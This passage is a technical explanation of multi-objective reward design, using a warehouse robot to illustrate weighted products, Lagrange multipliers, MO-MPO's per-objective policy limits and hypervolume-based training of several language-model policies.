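In a weighted product, changing the unit of u1 by a factor of a multiplies every option's score by a^w1, so the ranking stays the same. The weights describe trade-offs between percentage changes. If parcels have a weight of 2 and safety has a weight of 1, a small percentage gain in parcels makes up for a percentage loss of safety twice as large. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of ln ui, so for large positive objectives, adding SFELLA's curves gives nearly the same ranking as an equally weighted product.

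The designer no longer has to choose a unit but does have to choose a zero. The robot's breakages count against it, so we need a positive measure of safety, such as the number of breakages avoided out of some total. Suppose the weights are equal:

| Breakages avoided out of | Fast | Medium | Careful | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 × 1 = 400 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | Medium |
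| 100 | 400 × 96 = 38,400 | 300 × 99 = 29,700 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | Fast |

Both versions describe the same breakages. This change would only add a constant to every total in a weighted sum, but it changes the winner in a product. The product suits quantities with a natural zero, such as income or speed, better than scores from a trained reward model. The product also rules out any option that scores zero on one objective, as it did with Careful earlier, which makes sense only if zero means failure.

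### Setting a limit and finding the weight

A manager who can't say how many parcels a breakage is worth may still know how many breakages are tolerable. The algorithm can then work out the weight. Consider again the robot that can run at any speed, moving 200 + 100·√b parcels an hour with b breakages, for b up to 4. It should move as many parcels as it can with b at most L. The standard method, due to Lagrange, subtracts a price k for each breakage over the limit:

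200 + 100·√b − k·(b − L)

For a fixed k, the robot's best speed is where the slope of this expression is zero:

50/√b = k, so b = (50/k)²

If the limit is one breakage an hour, b has to be 1, which gives k = 50 and 300 parcels. The weight k is called a Lagrange multiplier.

An algorithm can find it without knowing the formula. It lets the robot work, compares the breakages with the limit, and adjusts the weight:

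new k = old k + step size × (breakages − limit)

The weight never goes below zero. With a step size of 5 and a starting weight of k = 25, the robot first breaks four things an hour, so k rises to 25 + 5 × 3 = 40. At that weight it breaks 1.56 things an hour, so k rises to 42.8. The changes get smaller as k approaches 50. If we count parcels in pallets of 50 instead, the multiplier comes out as 1 pallet, and the robot behaves the same way.

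The manager can also use the multiplier to estimate how many more parcels a looser limit would allow. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 breakages allows about 4.9 more parcels an hour, close to the estimate of 0.1 × 50 = 5 given by the multiplier of 50. A manager who would give up only 45 parcels to avoid a breakage can conclude that the limit is slightly too strict.

With a limit of five breakages an hour, the multiplier falls to zero, because the robot breaks only four an hour even at top speed. The robot then gets no credit for breaking fewer. If the manager instead demands at least 450 parcels an hour, which no speed can deliver, the weight on parcels keeps rising until nothing else has any influence. Ranking the limits by importance can help when they conflict. Tercan and Prabhu suggest imposing the most important limit first and adding the others one at a time until the system can't meet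 them all. With K objectives, this means solving up to about K problems.

Girgis and colleagues used multipliers of this kind to meet their targets for correctness and formatting in school mathematics. A designer can easily say what share of answers should be correct, but targets for a reward model's scores are harder to choose because the scores have no natural unit or zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention a 2023 method for training language models, by Ted Moskovitz and others, that sets a threshold for each reward and finds it by checking against ground truth.

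### Limiting how far each objective can move the policy

Sometimes the designer can't name a sensible limit either. For example, it is hard to predict how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task, as Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues note in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020). Their method, MO-MPO, replaces each weight with a limit εi on how far objective i may move the policy in one training step.

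Let π(a) be the current probability of action a in some situation, and let Qi(a) be the reward of type i that the agent expects after taking it. For each objective, MO-MPO calculates a new set of probabilities that favours actions with a high Qi:

qi(a) is proportional to π(a)·exp(Qi(a)/ηi)

The temperature ηi controls how far qi moves from π. The algorithm chooses ηi so that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between qi and π stays within εi. It then trains one new policy to match all the qi as closely as possible, while limiting the total change in policy.

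Multiplying an objective by 20 also multiplies its temperature ηi by 20 for the same εi, so Qi/ηi and the update stay the same.

For small limits, we can work out what the method does to the weights. The divergence is then approximately σi²/(2ηi²), where σi is the standard deviation of Qi over the actions the policy might take. Setting this equal to εi gives

1/ηi ≈ √(2εi)/σi

So each step behaves approximately like a step on a weighted sum, with σi as the normaliser and √(2εi) as the priority. If the warehouse robot starts by choosing its three policies with equal probability and both limits are 0.01, the temperatures are about 577 for parcels and 12 for breakages. Their ratio is 48, the same exchange rate that the standard deviation gave earlier. Because of the square root, doubling an objective's weight requires quadrupling its limit.

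Abdolmaleki and colleagues first compared MO-MPO with a weighted sum on a choice between three actions. The two methods learned similar policies when both rewards had similar scales. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, MO-MPO's choices stayed the same, but the weighted sum chose the best action for the first reward even when its weights favoured the second.

The same contrast appeared when a simulated human figure had to run without using too much energy. When the energy penalty was ten times as large, the weighted sum no longer produced fast runners, but MO-MPO did. When a real robot arm had to put a peg in a hole without pressing too hard, MO-MPO improved on both objectives throughout training, while policies trained with two different weighted sums concentrated on one objective at first. Each result in the robot arm test came from a single policy.

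The weighted sum did better on one measure when the figure had to imitate recorded human movements. Its policies covered a larger volume of possible trade-offs, 3.86 against 3.41. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the additional policies gave one objective far too much or too little priority.

MO-MPO is good evidence that an algorithm can correct for scale during training, but it shares two drawbacks of standardising rewards. The exchange rate changes as the agent learns, and noise can have a strong influence when the actions barely differ. It is somewhat steadier than standardising within each prompt, because it uses one temperature per objective for all situations.

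The limits are also hard to interpret. A manager can judge whether one breakage an hour is acceptable, but not whether breakages should have a limit of 0.01 or 0.04.

### Choosing after training

Abdolmaleki and colleagues had to train a new policy for every combination of limits. In a treasure-hunting game, they found all ten policies on the Pareto front, but it took 303 combinations. They planned to extend the method by training one policy that takes the limits as an input, or by choosing the combinations more cleverly.

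In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) train several language-model policies together, usually five, without asking for any preferences. The policies differ only in the final layer of a shared network, so five take little more memory than one.

To keep the policies different, the method maximises the area that they cover jointly. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle from zero to its two scores, and overlapping parts count only once, so two nearly identical policies cover little more area than one. Changing the unit of an objective multiplies every area by the same number and doesn't affect which set of policies is best. Moving an objective's zero does affect which set is best, as with the weighted product, and the designer must set the zero as a parameter of the method.

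Someone still has to choose one of the finished policies. A manager who picks Medium over Fast and Careful accepts a range of exchange rates, but can do so by comparing results instead of guessing a number beforehand. This works well with three policies and two objectives, but with five language models and six objectives, the comparison may be as hard as setting the weights.
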